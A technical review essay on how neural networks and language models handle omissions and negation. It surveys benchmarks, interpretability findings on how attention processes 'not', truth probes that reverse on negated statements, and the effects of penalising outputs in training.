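Their explanation is that a feature can't learn to reduce a response until something else has produced one. This can slow learning, as a short calculation shows. A linear model is trained on ten scenes, each in one version with a person and one without. It has one weight per scene and one for the person, all starting at zero. With a step size of 0.1, every prediction comes within 0.05 of its target after 150 steps if a person signals food, and after 662 steps if a person signals no food.

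In the first case the output depends almost entirely on the weight for "person", and half of the photographs train it. In the second, training has to raise ten scene weights before the negative weight for "person" has anything to subtract from, and each scene appears in only a tenth of the photographs. Adding one constant bias, which supplies positive activation in every scene, cuts the two figures to 112 and 134. Most of the gap therefore came from the missing positive activation, which the green-pixel network got from its red and blue pixels. The small remaining gap comes from coding features as 0 and 1.

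Soto and Wasserman built their model to explain pigeon behavior, and it uses randomly generated features rather than real images. To test a deep network directly, researchers could train one copy to detect people and another to detect their absence, using the same photographs and number of steps. A classifier with two outputs and random starting weights should learn both tasks equally well on average, because gradient descent is symmetric between the two outputs. A difference would be more likely with a single output that starts near zero and has no bias, or with labels such as "Yes" that already have a meaning from pretraining.

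### Noticing what a text leaves out

The skin-lesion classifier was trained on images containing hundreds of patches, so it had already learned a patch detector that it could use to register when a patch was missing. A model that checks a document for omissions often has no detector for the missing content, because almost anything could be missing.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the easiest version of this task by giving language models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2% on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false reports. A separate test on the poems and code inserted lines instead of removing them. The three models tested scored at least 86.2%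 on insertions, and their scores on omissions were 56.9% lower on average.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the operation that lets a language model combine information from different parts of a text. Attention works by matching each position against the others, and a deleted line leaves no position to match. Consistent with this, scores rose by 35.7% on average when a placeholder marked each gap. But the placeholder also shows where to look, so it would help under almost any explanation. The comparison with insertions is also uneven, because the inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, and a sentence about Hogwarts stands out in a poem or a block of code even to a reader who never sees the original.

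*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic task. The researchers took accurate notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies, some with a fact removed and others with something added or altered. AI judges read the consultation transcript and assessed each note. Across eight judge designs, the judge rated the flawed copy below the accurate one in 79–94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50–63% of pairs with an omission. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%. Two of the designs showed a similar gap with a judge model from a different developer.

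Some of the gap arises because the notes often state a fact more than once. The best design was right in 53% of pairs when another full statement of the removed fact survived elsewhere, and in 69% when no trace survived, still well short of its 94% for additions and alterations. People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, although they missed most of both.

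Rewording the instructions and taking several votes did little to help the judges. It worked better to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. One version caught 36.9% of notes with omissions while wrongly flagging 6.2% of accurate ones. The list specifies what to look for, much as training did for the skin-lesion classifier, so the judge can count a missing fact against the note.

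## What negation benchmarks have found in language models

Since at least 2020, researchers have tested whether language models handle negation correctly. Fairly recent models still fail often, though the tests account for part of the failure. Negation should be easier to handle than omission, because a negated sentence names what is absent. Given "The patient has no fever," a model doesn't have to guess what might be missing. It only has to recognize that "no" negates "fever."

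### How the tests work

The simplest test gives a model an unfinished sentence with and without "not", like the prompts about flying animals from Zhou and colleagues. They measured accuracy on the negated prompts, called negative accuracy, and sensitivity to negation, which is the share of prompt pairs in which adding "not" moves the model's preference in the right direction, even if the shift is too small to make its answer correct. Sensitivity was above 95% for all six models, but they got only about half of the negated prompts right.

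In other tests, the model must decide whether one sentence implies another. One test set described in *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) includes the sentence "Not the first time that they pulled that off". The "not" applies only to "the first time", so the sentence implies that they did pull it off. A model that treats every "not" as negating the whole sentence would get this wrong.

In reading tests, a model answers questions about a passage that contains a negation. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) gives the example "John wasn't famous prior to his TV appearance", which a reader has to understand to answer "How did John become famous?" CondaQA, a large reading test from 2022, also edits its passages to reword the negation, change what it applies to, or remove it. A model counts as consistent on a passage and its edits only if it answers correctly for every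 version.

The usual test for images is to pick the right caption. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark called NegBench. One of its photographs shows a motorbike and no people. The correct caption is "There is no person in this image", and one of the three wrong ones is "This image does not feature a motorbike". A model that ignored the negations would probably score this wrong caption higher than the correct one, because it mentions something in the photograph.

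On a question with two options, a model that ignores "not" gives a wrong answer whenever it knows the fact. Suppose a model gets a share a of the original questions right and takes account of "not" in a share r of cases. If the two are independent,

accuracy on negated questions = r·a + (1 − r)(1 − a)

A weak model with a = 0.5 scores 50% whatever r is. A model that is more accurate on questions without negation but usually answers as if "not" were absent, with a = 0.8 and r = 0.2, scores 32%. A model with both at 0.9 scores 82%. Accuracy on negated questions can therefore fall before it rises as models improve.

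### The older tests

In 2020, Kassner and Schütze studied models from the generation of BERT, a 2018 language model, and argued that pretraining alone doesn't teach models enough about negation. According to Zhou and colleagues, later studies qualified this by showing that some of those models do respond to negation when they have enough context.

NeQA, a multiple-choice test from 2023, became known because larger models at first did worse on it. *Language models are not naysayers* reported a similar trend for GPT-3 and its contemporaries on several other tests, with larger models either no better or less sensitive to negation. Tan and Blanco have since run some small newer models on the older tests and compared them with published scores:

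| Model | CondaQA | NeQA | ScoNe-NLI (inference pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 46.8% | 70% | 62.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.1% | 42% | 64.4% |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 54.0% | – | – |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003 | – | 71% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.6% | 38% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.9% | 63% | 53.4% |

BERT and RoBERTa had extra training for each type of task, while the other models only received instructions. Tan and Blanco take BERT's lead over RoBERTa on NeQA as consistent with larger models doing worse. This is weak evidence because the two models are almost the same size. The larger of the two Llama models did much better than the smaller one.

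On CondaQA, Llama 3.2 3B was consistent across all versions of a passage only 14.8% of the time. It was consistent 62.5% of the time when an edit only reworded the negation, and 30.1% when the edit changed what the negation applied to. Rewording leaves the answer unchanged, so a model can be consistent there without detecting the edit. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had almost the same pattern of scores. Llama 3.2 3B is tiny by current standards, so its scores leave open how a frontier model would perform on CondaQA.

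### Recent results on text

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They turned questions from six existing benchmarks into pairs such as "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?", leaving any accompanying documents or images unchanged. They then counted how often each model, having answered the original question correctly, gave the same answer to the negated version.

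| Model | Original questions right | Same answer after negation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (text only) | 39.3% | 71.1% |

This is a good control for knowledge, since every counted failure involves a fact the model had just got right. A model that ignored "not" would repeat its original answer every time, so all of these models took account of the word in some cases. When they changed their answer, the new one was almost always the right type of thing, such as another city. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

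However, people rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of India?", so a model might reasonably treat "not" as a typing error and answer the question without it. This may explain some of the 40–50% failure rate for the two commercial models, neither of which is the strongest its developer now offers.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about what follows from a statement. For example, "Savir must be at the party" implies that he will probably be there. Average accuracy across the models fell from 71.0% when the question began "Is it true that" to 58.4% when it began "Is it false that".

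The gap was far larger for some other wordings. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly answered 78.1% of questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 20.8% of the same questions when they used "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of "Yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. Hasan and colleagues note that English speakers often use "Is it not correct that …?" to invite agreement. On that reading "Yes" is the right answer, but the benchmark counts it as wrong.

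A second scoring problem affects the questions about conclusions that don't follow. For example, "Savir might be at the party" doesn't establish that he will probably be there. The benchmark counts "Yes" as the correct answer to "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?", but "might" leaves the matter open, so "No" is at least as defensible. On conclusions that do follow, Opus 4.7 drops from 89.2% on positive questions to 76.2% on negated ones, and Sonnet 4.6 drops from 99.4% to 63.6%. GPT-5.4-mini does slightly better on the negated ones. Even these gaps probably overstate the effect of negation, because some of the negated questions begin "Does it not follow that", which also invites agreement.

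Hasan and colleagues also found that many models favour one answer regardless of the question, which can look like a failure of negation. When the conclusion followed, Qwen3 0.6B answered 99.7% of positive questions correctly but only 16.0% of negated ones. When the conclusion didn't follow, it answered only 3.0% of positive questions correctly, because it said "Yes" to almost everything. A matched control for yes-or-no questions therefore needs "Yes" and "No" to be correct equally often in the positive and negated versions. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50% both on questions where "Yes" was correct and on questions where "No" was.

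*Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) tests whether a model can identify which part of a sentence to negate. The model must choose a sentence's logical negation from four options. For "The singer who won the prize lives in Oslo", the right answer would be "The singer who won the prize doesn't live in Oslo". The wrong options would be a sentence that negates only the relative clause ("The singer who didn't win the prize lives in Oslo"), one that contradicts the original without negating it ("The singer who won the prize lives in Paris") and a paraphrase.

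| Model | No examples | Five examples | After training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.5% | 60.0% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 66.7% | 75.8% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.9% | 62.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 54.5% | 70.0% | 78.3% |

Random guessing would score 25%. In four base models with 7–8 billion parameters, about two thirds or more of the errors were sentences that negated the wrong part, while only 3–6% were paraphrases. The models could tell that the sentence had to change but often put the "not" in the wrong place. The test has no positive version, so it can't show that negating a sentence is harder than turning it into a question, for example. *Thunder-KoNUBench*, a Korean benchmark from the same group (Jung, So and colleagues), does report that models perform worse when negation is present.

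Better prompts help a little. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) tested prompts that warn the model about negation and prompts that give it a persona. These raised overall accuracy by up to 3.17% over the strongest alternatives, and accuracy on what they call distractor negation by up to 25.14%. Both figures are maximums, so typical gains would be smaller. Reordering a prompt's parts without changing its meaning made results unstable, which suggests that the models' handling of negation is easily disrupted.

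### Pictures and captions

The failures were more extreme in CLIP, a widely used model that converts images and captions into lists of numbers and measures how well they match. On one collection of photographs, Alhamoud and colleagues found that CLIP chose the correct caption 82% of the time when that caption described what was in the picture, but 3% of the time when it named what was absent. Guessing would give 25%, so CLIP must have systematically chosen wrong captions, as a model would if it matched the nouns and ignored "no". Consistent with this, CLIP converted captions such as "This image includes a dog" and "This image does not include a dog" into similar lists of numbers.

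These two groups of questions aren't perfectly matched, because one asks about objects in the picture and the other about missing ones. NegBench's search task has a better control. It adds a true statement about something missing from the picture to an ordinary caption and checks whether a model still finds the right picture among its first five results. On ordinary photographs, this lowered the success rate of three versions of CLIP by about 7 or 8 percentage points. For another model, the drop reached 23 points on a collection containing pairs of synthetic images that differed in a single object.

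The medical results are harder to interpret. Two specialised models lost 15.8 and 33.2 points when the task changed from choosing between two conditions to deciding whether an X-ray showed one condition or not. Those are different diagnostic questions, so the word "not" may not be the only cause of the drops.

A likely cause of CLIP's trouble with negation is that its training captions contain little of it, since people rarely mention what a photograph lacks. LLaVA, a chatbot, did much better than CLIP on the same caption questions. It combines CLIP's image network with a language model, so its advantage probably comes from how it processes text. Alhamoud and colleagues then trained CLIP on millions of synthetic captions with negations. This raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs from 39.2% to 54.4%, while training on the same amount of source material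 with ordinary captions lowered it to 34.7%.

The gain in image search was less specific to negation. Success on negated searches rose from 48.0% to 57.8% with some of the new captions, but it also rose to 54.5% with ordinary ones, so about two thirds of the improvement came from extra training of any kind. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the problem comes partly from how such models compare images with text, not just from scarce data. The results fit that view too, since 54.4% is still a poor score on a four-way choice.

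### When "not" gives the label away

A model can also score well on negated sentences without understanding them, because "not" is a clue to the label. In one sentiment dataset, the word appeared 2,086 times in negative examples and 813 times in positive ones. In datasets of inference pairs, negation words tend to signal that the second sentence contradicts the first. Zhou and colleagues credit two 2018 studies with discovering such clues.

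Sun, Li and Lu (2023), in *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks*, explain how training picks up clues like this. They study simple, extremely wide networks that give each word a score and add the scores up. In the simplest of these networks, leaving out a term that is the same for all words, each word's score changes at a rate proportional to

the sum over training examples of: label × number of times the word appears × probability the model gives to the wrong label

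The label is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. If the model initially gives both labels a probability of 0.5 for every example, the total for "not" in the sentiment dataset is 0.5 × (813 − 2,086), or about −637. Training therefore gives "not" a negative score.

This is an inverse relationship, which the network learns easily, but it isn't negation. If word scores are added together and "good" scores +2 and "bad" scores −2, "not" has to score below −2 to make "not good" negative and above +2 to make "not bad" positive, so no single score works for both. Sun and colleagues find that a basic version of attention also learns links between single words and labels, whereas models that multiply the representations of neighbouring words capture combinations better. Full language models have many layers and can combine words in more complicated ways, but they can still use single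 words as clues to the label.

Training on negation can replace one shortcut with another. ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained specifically on negation, separates captions with "no" from captions without it. But Alhamoud and colleagues found that it places nearly all negated captions in the same spot in its embedding space, whatever the object, so it barely distinguishes "no cat" from "no dog".

Yoon and colleagues trained the language model Gemma 3 12B on negated questions with suitable alternative answers. The share of cases in which it changed its answer rose from 58.1% to 96.8%, but the model had largely learned to fall back on a few stock answers. When the stock answer was the one it should have avoided, it changed its answer in only 18.8% of cases, down from 34.2% before training.

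High scores after training on a benchmark need checking. Tan and Blanco report that BERT, after training on ordinary inference pairs, got only 6% of the negated pairs in a set called NMoNLI right. Training on such negation tests raised accuracy above 99% on several test sets, so BERT can learn the reversed answers. But every pair in NMoNLI contains a negation, so a model could learn the reversed rule there without using the word "not". A mixture of negated and positive pairs would be a stricter test.

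### Size, instruction training and reasoning

Larger models usually do better once they are past a certain size. Yoon and colleagues found that repeated answers fell from 60.9% to 37.4% between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models they tested. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions about images and found that accuracy first fell with size and then rose. The formula above predicts this pattern for models that learn facts before they learn to handle "not".

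Larger models aren't necessarily better at negation. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna answered more of the original questions correctly than Gemma 3 27B, but repeated those answers slightly or considerably more often. Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that larger versions of CLIP are no better at negation, although the scores are mixed. Accuracy rose from 27.0% in the smallest version to 38.3% in the largest on one set of photographs, but fell from 44.6% to 37.0% on synthetic images. Barreto and Jana found that, within a model family, accuracy correlated more closely with attention to negation words than with size.

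Instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, also helps. It raised Qwen2.5 3B from 49.5% to 66.7% on *Thunder-NUBench*, but the 7B model gained less than five points. Training models further on negation has had mixed results. Tan and Blanco trained models to predict whether the next sentence in an article would contain a negation, and RoBERTa's CondaQA score rose from 54.1% to as much as 68.0%. Most of that gain doesn't seem to depend on negation, because ordinary next-sentence training on sentences without it raised the score to 63.9%. Llama 3.2 3B gained at most 0.7 points.

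Reasoning may make the biggest difference, but we can't tell from Hasan and colleagues' results, because they turned it off wherever they could. A model that reasons before answering can restate "What is not the capital of India?" as "Name any other city", which should prevent many of the simpler mistakes. A standard reward model doesn't reason before scoring, so the failures of models that answer immediately are probably a better guide to how it will handle "not".

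## How a language model processes the word not

A language model that completes "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "frog" may have failed to process "not", or one part of the network may have processed it correctly and another part overridden the result. We can't tell which happened from the wrong answer alone. Zhou and colleagues looked inside several models and found good evidence of an override.

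### Right direction, wrong answer

The 648 prompt pairs come from 162 questions, each worded in four ways, such as "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:". The positive version in each pair has "indeed" in place of "not".

A language model gives every possible next word a score called a logit. If one word's logit is d higher than another's, the model gives it e^d times the probability. The logits in this example are invented:

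| Prompt | "frog" | "dog" | "dog" minus "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a | 14 | 8 | −6 |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is a | 11 | 10 | −1 |

On the positive prompt, "frog" is about 400 times as probable as "dog". On the negated prompt, it is only 2.7 times as probable, a large shift in the right direction, but the answer is still "frog". This pair counts as a success for sensitivity because the value in the last column went up, but as a failure for negative accuracy because it is still below zero. This is how the six models could have a sensitivity of 95.1% to 97.8% despite their low negative accuracy.

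High sensitivity is weak evidence by itself. A model that merely became less certain whenever a prompt contained "not" would also have high sensitivity, because its preference for "frog" would shrink. But that wouldn't put "dog" ahead of "frog", and the models ranked the right answer first on about half of the negated prompts, so they must be doing something more. Negative accuracy was still only 52.8% to 64.2% when the researchers averaged the logits of several right and several wrong answers per prompt, so an unlucky choice of answers doesn't explain the low accuracy.

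### Building "not an amphibian"

A language model keeps a separate list of numbers, called a state, for each position in the prompt. In every layer, attention copies information between positions, and a feedforward network then processes each position separately. The next word depends on the state at the last position, so information about "not" has to reach that position and combine with "amphibian" somewhere along the way.

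Zhou and colleagues traced this route in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and in Mistral 7B. Attention in the early layers copies information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". By layer 4, a simple classifier could identify negated prompts almost perfectly from the state at that position. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, and the classifier may have partly relied on detecting "indeed" in the positive prompts.

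To find the layers that pass the information on, the researchers restricted attention a few layers at a time, letting the last position attend only to itself and to the first token, a marker with no content. This is a fairly small change, since those two positions already receive 64% to 80% of the last position's attention. In Llama, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when the researchers did this around layer 14. Swapping in the attention output from the positive prompt also pointed to the middle layers.

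The middle layers could process "not" in either of two ways. Under the **suppression** hypothesis, the model makes animals in general more likely and then makes amphibians less likely. Under the **construction** hypothesis, it forms a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly makes other animals, such as mammals, more likely.

The researchers compared these hypotheses by applying the model's output weights to the attention output to see which words it promoted and suppressed. The attention output promoted "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". It also suppressed some words, such as "Europeans" and "european" when the prompt excluded Europe.

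A second language model then checked the ten most favoured words in each of layers 10 to 18 and found at least one related to the negated phrase in over 80% of prompts. A similar check of the most disfavoured words found one related to the excluded concept in over 30% of prompts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both methods but rely mainly on construction.

The two percentages are hard to compare because every prompt had 90 chances of a match, with ten words at each of nine layers, and many more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia". Checking the same words against an unrelated phrase would show how many matches arise by chance. The location of the matches is more convincing, because they were most common at layer 14, where switching off attention did the most damage.

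In Llama, feedforward networks in roughly layers 17 to 25 then turn the representation into particular answers. For example, after a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one component of a feedforward network's output favoured "Windows" and ".exe". The researchers found components like this for only 8 of the roughly 20 prompts they inspected by hand, so this step has the least evidence behind it.

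### The shortcut in later attention

If the middle layers build the right representation, something in the later layers must interfere with it. In Llama, switching off attention around layer 17 raised accuracy on negated prompts. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried switching off all attention at the last position from a given layer onward. The table shows the starting layer that worked best for each model.

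| Model | Negative accuracy, full model | Negative accuracy, later attention off | Off from layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

The later attention seems to promote whatever usually goes with the words in the prompt, so "amphibian" makes "frog" more likely with or without "not" before it. Pretraining would tend to produce this shortcut because the usual association is right in most sentences. The shortcut is hardly necessary for positive prompts, because their accuracy was already close to normal by the layers in the table.

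Choosing the best layer on the same prompts inflates the gains somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the 17-point gain in Llama or the 21-point gain in Mistral. About a third of the answers to negated prompts were still wrong, so the later attention can't be the only source of error.

Copies of OLMo 2 from many points in pretraining show when the bias develops. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early on, then recovered and levelled off. Random guessing would have kept accuracy near 50%, so the dip suggests that OLMo 2 was systematically choosing the associated answer. It was sensitive to "not" from an early stage, but the effect was too weak to outweigh what it was learning about frogs and amphibians. The fall and rise in accuracy on NegVQA as model size increases may have a similar cause.

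These results come from base models with roughly 7 billion parameters. The researchers traced the attention steps in only two of them and the feedforward step only in Llama. Every prompt is a request for an X that is not Y, using an explicit word such as "not", "no" or "cannot". The models may process "unhappy", "seldom" or "nobody" differently. Post-training or reasoning could also weaken the shortcut.

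### When the prompt doesn't name what to exclude

Unlike the phrase "not an amphibian", the question "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't name what to exclude, so a model has to use its knowledge that Madrid is the capital to avoid answering "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues studied how four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, handle questions like this. They favor the explanation that the model suppresses the excluded answer.

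In Gemma, information about "not" goes mainly to words such as "the capital of" and from there to the last position, where it changes the model's internal state in much the same way whatever the question is. When the researchers subtracted the average change, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

This change weakens attention to "Spain", which makes the model less likely to retrieve "Madrid". Other parts of the attention layers strengthen the general category, here cities. Some units in the feedforward networks then promote a default member of that category, such as "Paris". The defaults are similar whichever answer the model has to exclude, so the model doesn't seem to work out "any city except Madrid". This process goes wrong if the default is the answer to exclude.

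When the model repeated its original answer, the same changes occurred but were weaker. In one part of the attention layers, for example, the share of attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, and from 38.1% to 17.2% when it didn't.

Yoon and colleagues' interventions suggest that weak promotion contributes more to these failures than weak suppression does, although the researchers largely blame suppression. In cases where the model had repeated its answer, removing the information that selected parts of the attention layers took from words such as "Spain" changed only 5.1% of answers. Doubling the effect of negation on selected feedforward units changed 41.4%, although some of those units may also suppress the original answer.

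On this reading, both papers find that promoting an alternative has a larger effect than suppressing the original, but they disagree about whether the alternative depends on what the model must exclude. The difference may come from the prompts, because "gas" has natural alternatives such as "solid", whereas no city is the opposite of Madrid.

The researchers also tested a training method that exaggerates the model's own response to "not", with a larger correction when the model was confident in its original answer. After they trained Gemma on one benchmark, the share of changed answers on the other five rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. Unlike ordinary training on negated questions, this method barely reduced the variety of the answers. When the model's stock alternative was the answer to avoid, the share of changed answers rose only from 34.2% to 40.2%.

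### Why truth probes reverse on negated statements

A reward model scores finished text, so how a network represents a complete negated statement may matter more for reward modeling than how it predicts the next word. Researchers have studied these representations by training probes to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested such probes on LLaMA 30B. They trained the probes on statements without negation about topics such as animals and cities. The probes were right on 81% to 83% of statements about a new topic, scientific facts, but on only 37% to 41% of negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have done better.

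The researchers then added the affirmative scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in the training data, rather than truth itself. But the 550 negated statements made up only about 3% of the new training data, so this was a weak test of whether negated examples can fix the problem.

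In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest that the probes may be detecting close association. Beijing and China are closely associated even in the false statement "The city of Beijing is not in China". A feature that tracks association therefore correlates positively with truth among affirmative statements and negatively among negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot learn this reversal.

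For statements about which country a city is in, the correlation between truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement was 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones. The model therefore tended to assign higher probability to false negated statements than to true ones. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the country it assigned the highest probability was France.

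The problem also occurs with pairs of opposite words. Marks and Tegmark also used statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their counterparts with "smaller". In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements for "larger" was roughly opposite to the direction for "smaller". In the 70B version, true and false statements separated along a common direction for both words, as they would if the model represented truth independently of the relation in the sentence.

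### Two directions for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the reversal with two directions in the space of a model's activations. True and false statements separate in the same way along the general direction, G, whether or not they contain a negation. Along the polarity direction, P, true and false swap sides when the statement is negated. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The account then amounts to

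activations ≈ average + t·G + t·p·P

The product t·p is +1 whenever the sentence would be true without its "not". P therefore carries much the same information as close association.

A probe trained on affirmative statements only sees cases where p is +1, so in the simplest case it learns the direction G + P. Negated statements separate along G − P instead. The average gap between true and false negated statements on the probe's scale is proportional to

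(G + P)·(G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

If P is longer than G, the result is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. If P and G are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If P is shorter, the probe ranks true negated statements above false ones, but with a smaller gap than for affirmative statements.

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found an almost complete reversal in the small model Qwen2.5 1.5B. Vicidomini measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a complete reversal. The direction learned from affirmative statements scored 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, calculated from both types, scored 0.954 on negated statements.

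Bürger and colleagues used the general direction to build a lie detector. They reported 95% accuracy on simple lies and 82% on more realistic ones in their conference abstract, but 93.8% on a set of 52 realistic scenarios in their slides. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger acknowledged that the general direction could be a combination of other features rather than a single feature that the model uses. If so, the detector might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

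### How the reversal changes with depth and size

The balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means they almost always ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

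At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and G for about 10%. At layer 12 they accounted for about 33% each, and in later layers G accounted for more than P. Poulis and colleagues note that layer 12 is the one Bürger and colleagues analysed, and argue that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in a model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how it represents truth. Marks and Tegmark had found a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for affirmative and negated statements were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

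Larger and newer models seem to do better. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but worked on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as working, which is a low bar, and the team tested each model at only one layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly balanced, so a later layer might have given a better result.

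Later layers don't always solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann found their reversal in the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, though that model was older and their statements were less uniform. Prompt wording also matters. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the probe learned a direction almost perpendicular to the one it had learned without the question. Their largest model had 9 billion parameters, so these patterns may differ in frontier models.

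To test whether a model uses these directions, Marks and Tegmark shifted its activations for false statements towards "true" and checked whether it then labelled them "TRUE". A direction learned from affirmative statements about cities scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B, where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treated the false statements like true ones. Adding negated statements to the probe's training data raised the score to 0.85. The test used only affirmative statements about Spanish words, so it doesn't show that the model relies on the same direction when it judges negated statements.

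A language model can therefore represent a negated statement as false and still be likely to write it. The shortcut that Zhou and colleagues found affects the choice of the next word, and a common association can determine that choice even if the network also contains the right information.

A reward model's final layer works much like a probe, since it turns the last internal state into a single number instead of choosing a next word. If the training pairs favour true statements and nearly all of those statements are affirmative, the general direction G and the polarity direction P would predict the labels equally well, and gradient descent would probably give weight to both. If P were still longer than G in the last layer, the reward model would score false negated statements above true ones. Including enough negated statements in the training pairs would let the model learn to favour G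 over P, because only G predicts the right choice for both affirmative and negated statements.

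## Learning from penalised outputs, forbidden text and avoided options

Unlike a reward model, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning learns from its own answers, so a penalty changes both the chatbot and the answers it will learn from next. Two other kinds of negative feedback are easy to confuse with penalties. Some training documents carry a warning that their content is false or undesirable, and some systems learn whether an option was good only if they choose it.

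### Where the probability goes

The probabilities of all the answers a language model could give add up to 1, so making one answer less likely must make others more likely. The penalty itself doesn't specify which ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out what gradient descent does. For answers one word long, a gradient step changes the logits in these proportions:

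penalised answer: −(1 − its probability)

every other answer: +(its own probability)

The answers that are already most likely therefore gain the most. Suppose a model chooses between four answers, of which only B is right. The table shows the effect of one gradient step of size 0.5 that penalises either A, the model's most likely answer, or D, which it rarely gives.

| Answer | Before | After penalising A | After penalising D |
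|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 50% | 41% | 54% |
| B (right) | 30% | 37% | 29% |
| C (wrong) | 15% | 17% | 14% |
| D (wrong) | 5% | 5% | 3% |

When A, the model's most likely wrong answer, is penalised, the right answer gains about three quarters of the probability that A loses, although nothing in the training signal identified it as right. Penalising D makes D less likely, but it also makes the right answer less likely and A more likely. This happens because D has little probability to lose and A's logit rises by more than B's or C's.

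Researchers call this second result the squeezing effect. *SPS* (2026) describes it in reinforcement learning for language models, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in logistic regression, so it isn't specific to language models. The risk is probably greater when the penalised answers come from a fixed dataset. A model that learns from its own answers would give A ten times as often as D, so most penalties would fall on A. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains a language model on a fixed set of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. It can keep lowering the probability of a rejected response long after that response has become very unlikely, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that the squeezing gets stronger as this happens.

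The formula also explains why penalising a whole wrong solution doesn't ruin the model's grammar. Where the model is almost certain of the next word, one minus its probability is close to zero, so the penalty has little effect. Rewards have a different drawback, because raising the probability of the answer the model gave lowers the probability of all the others, including other right answers.

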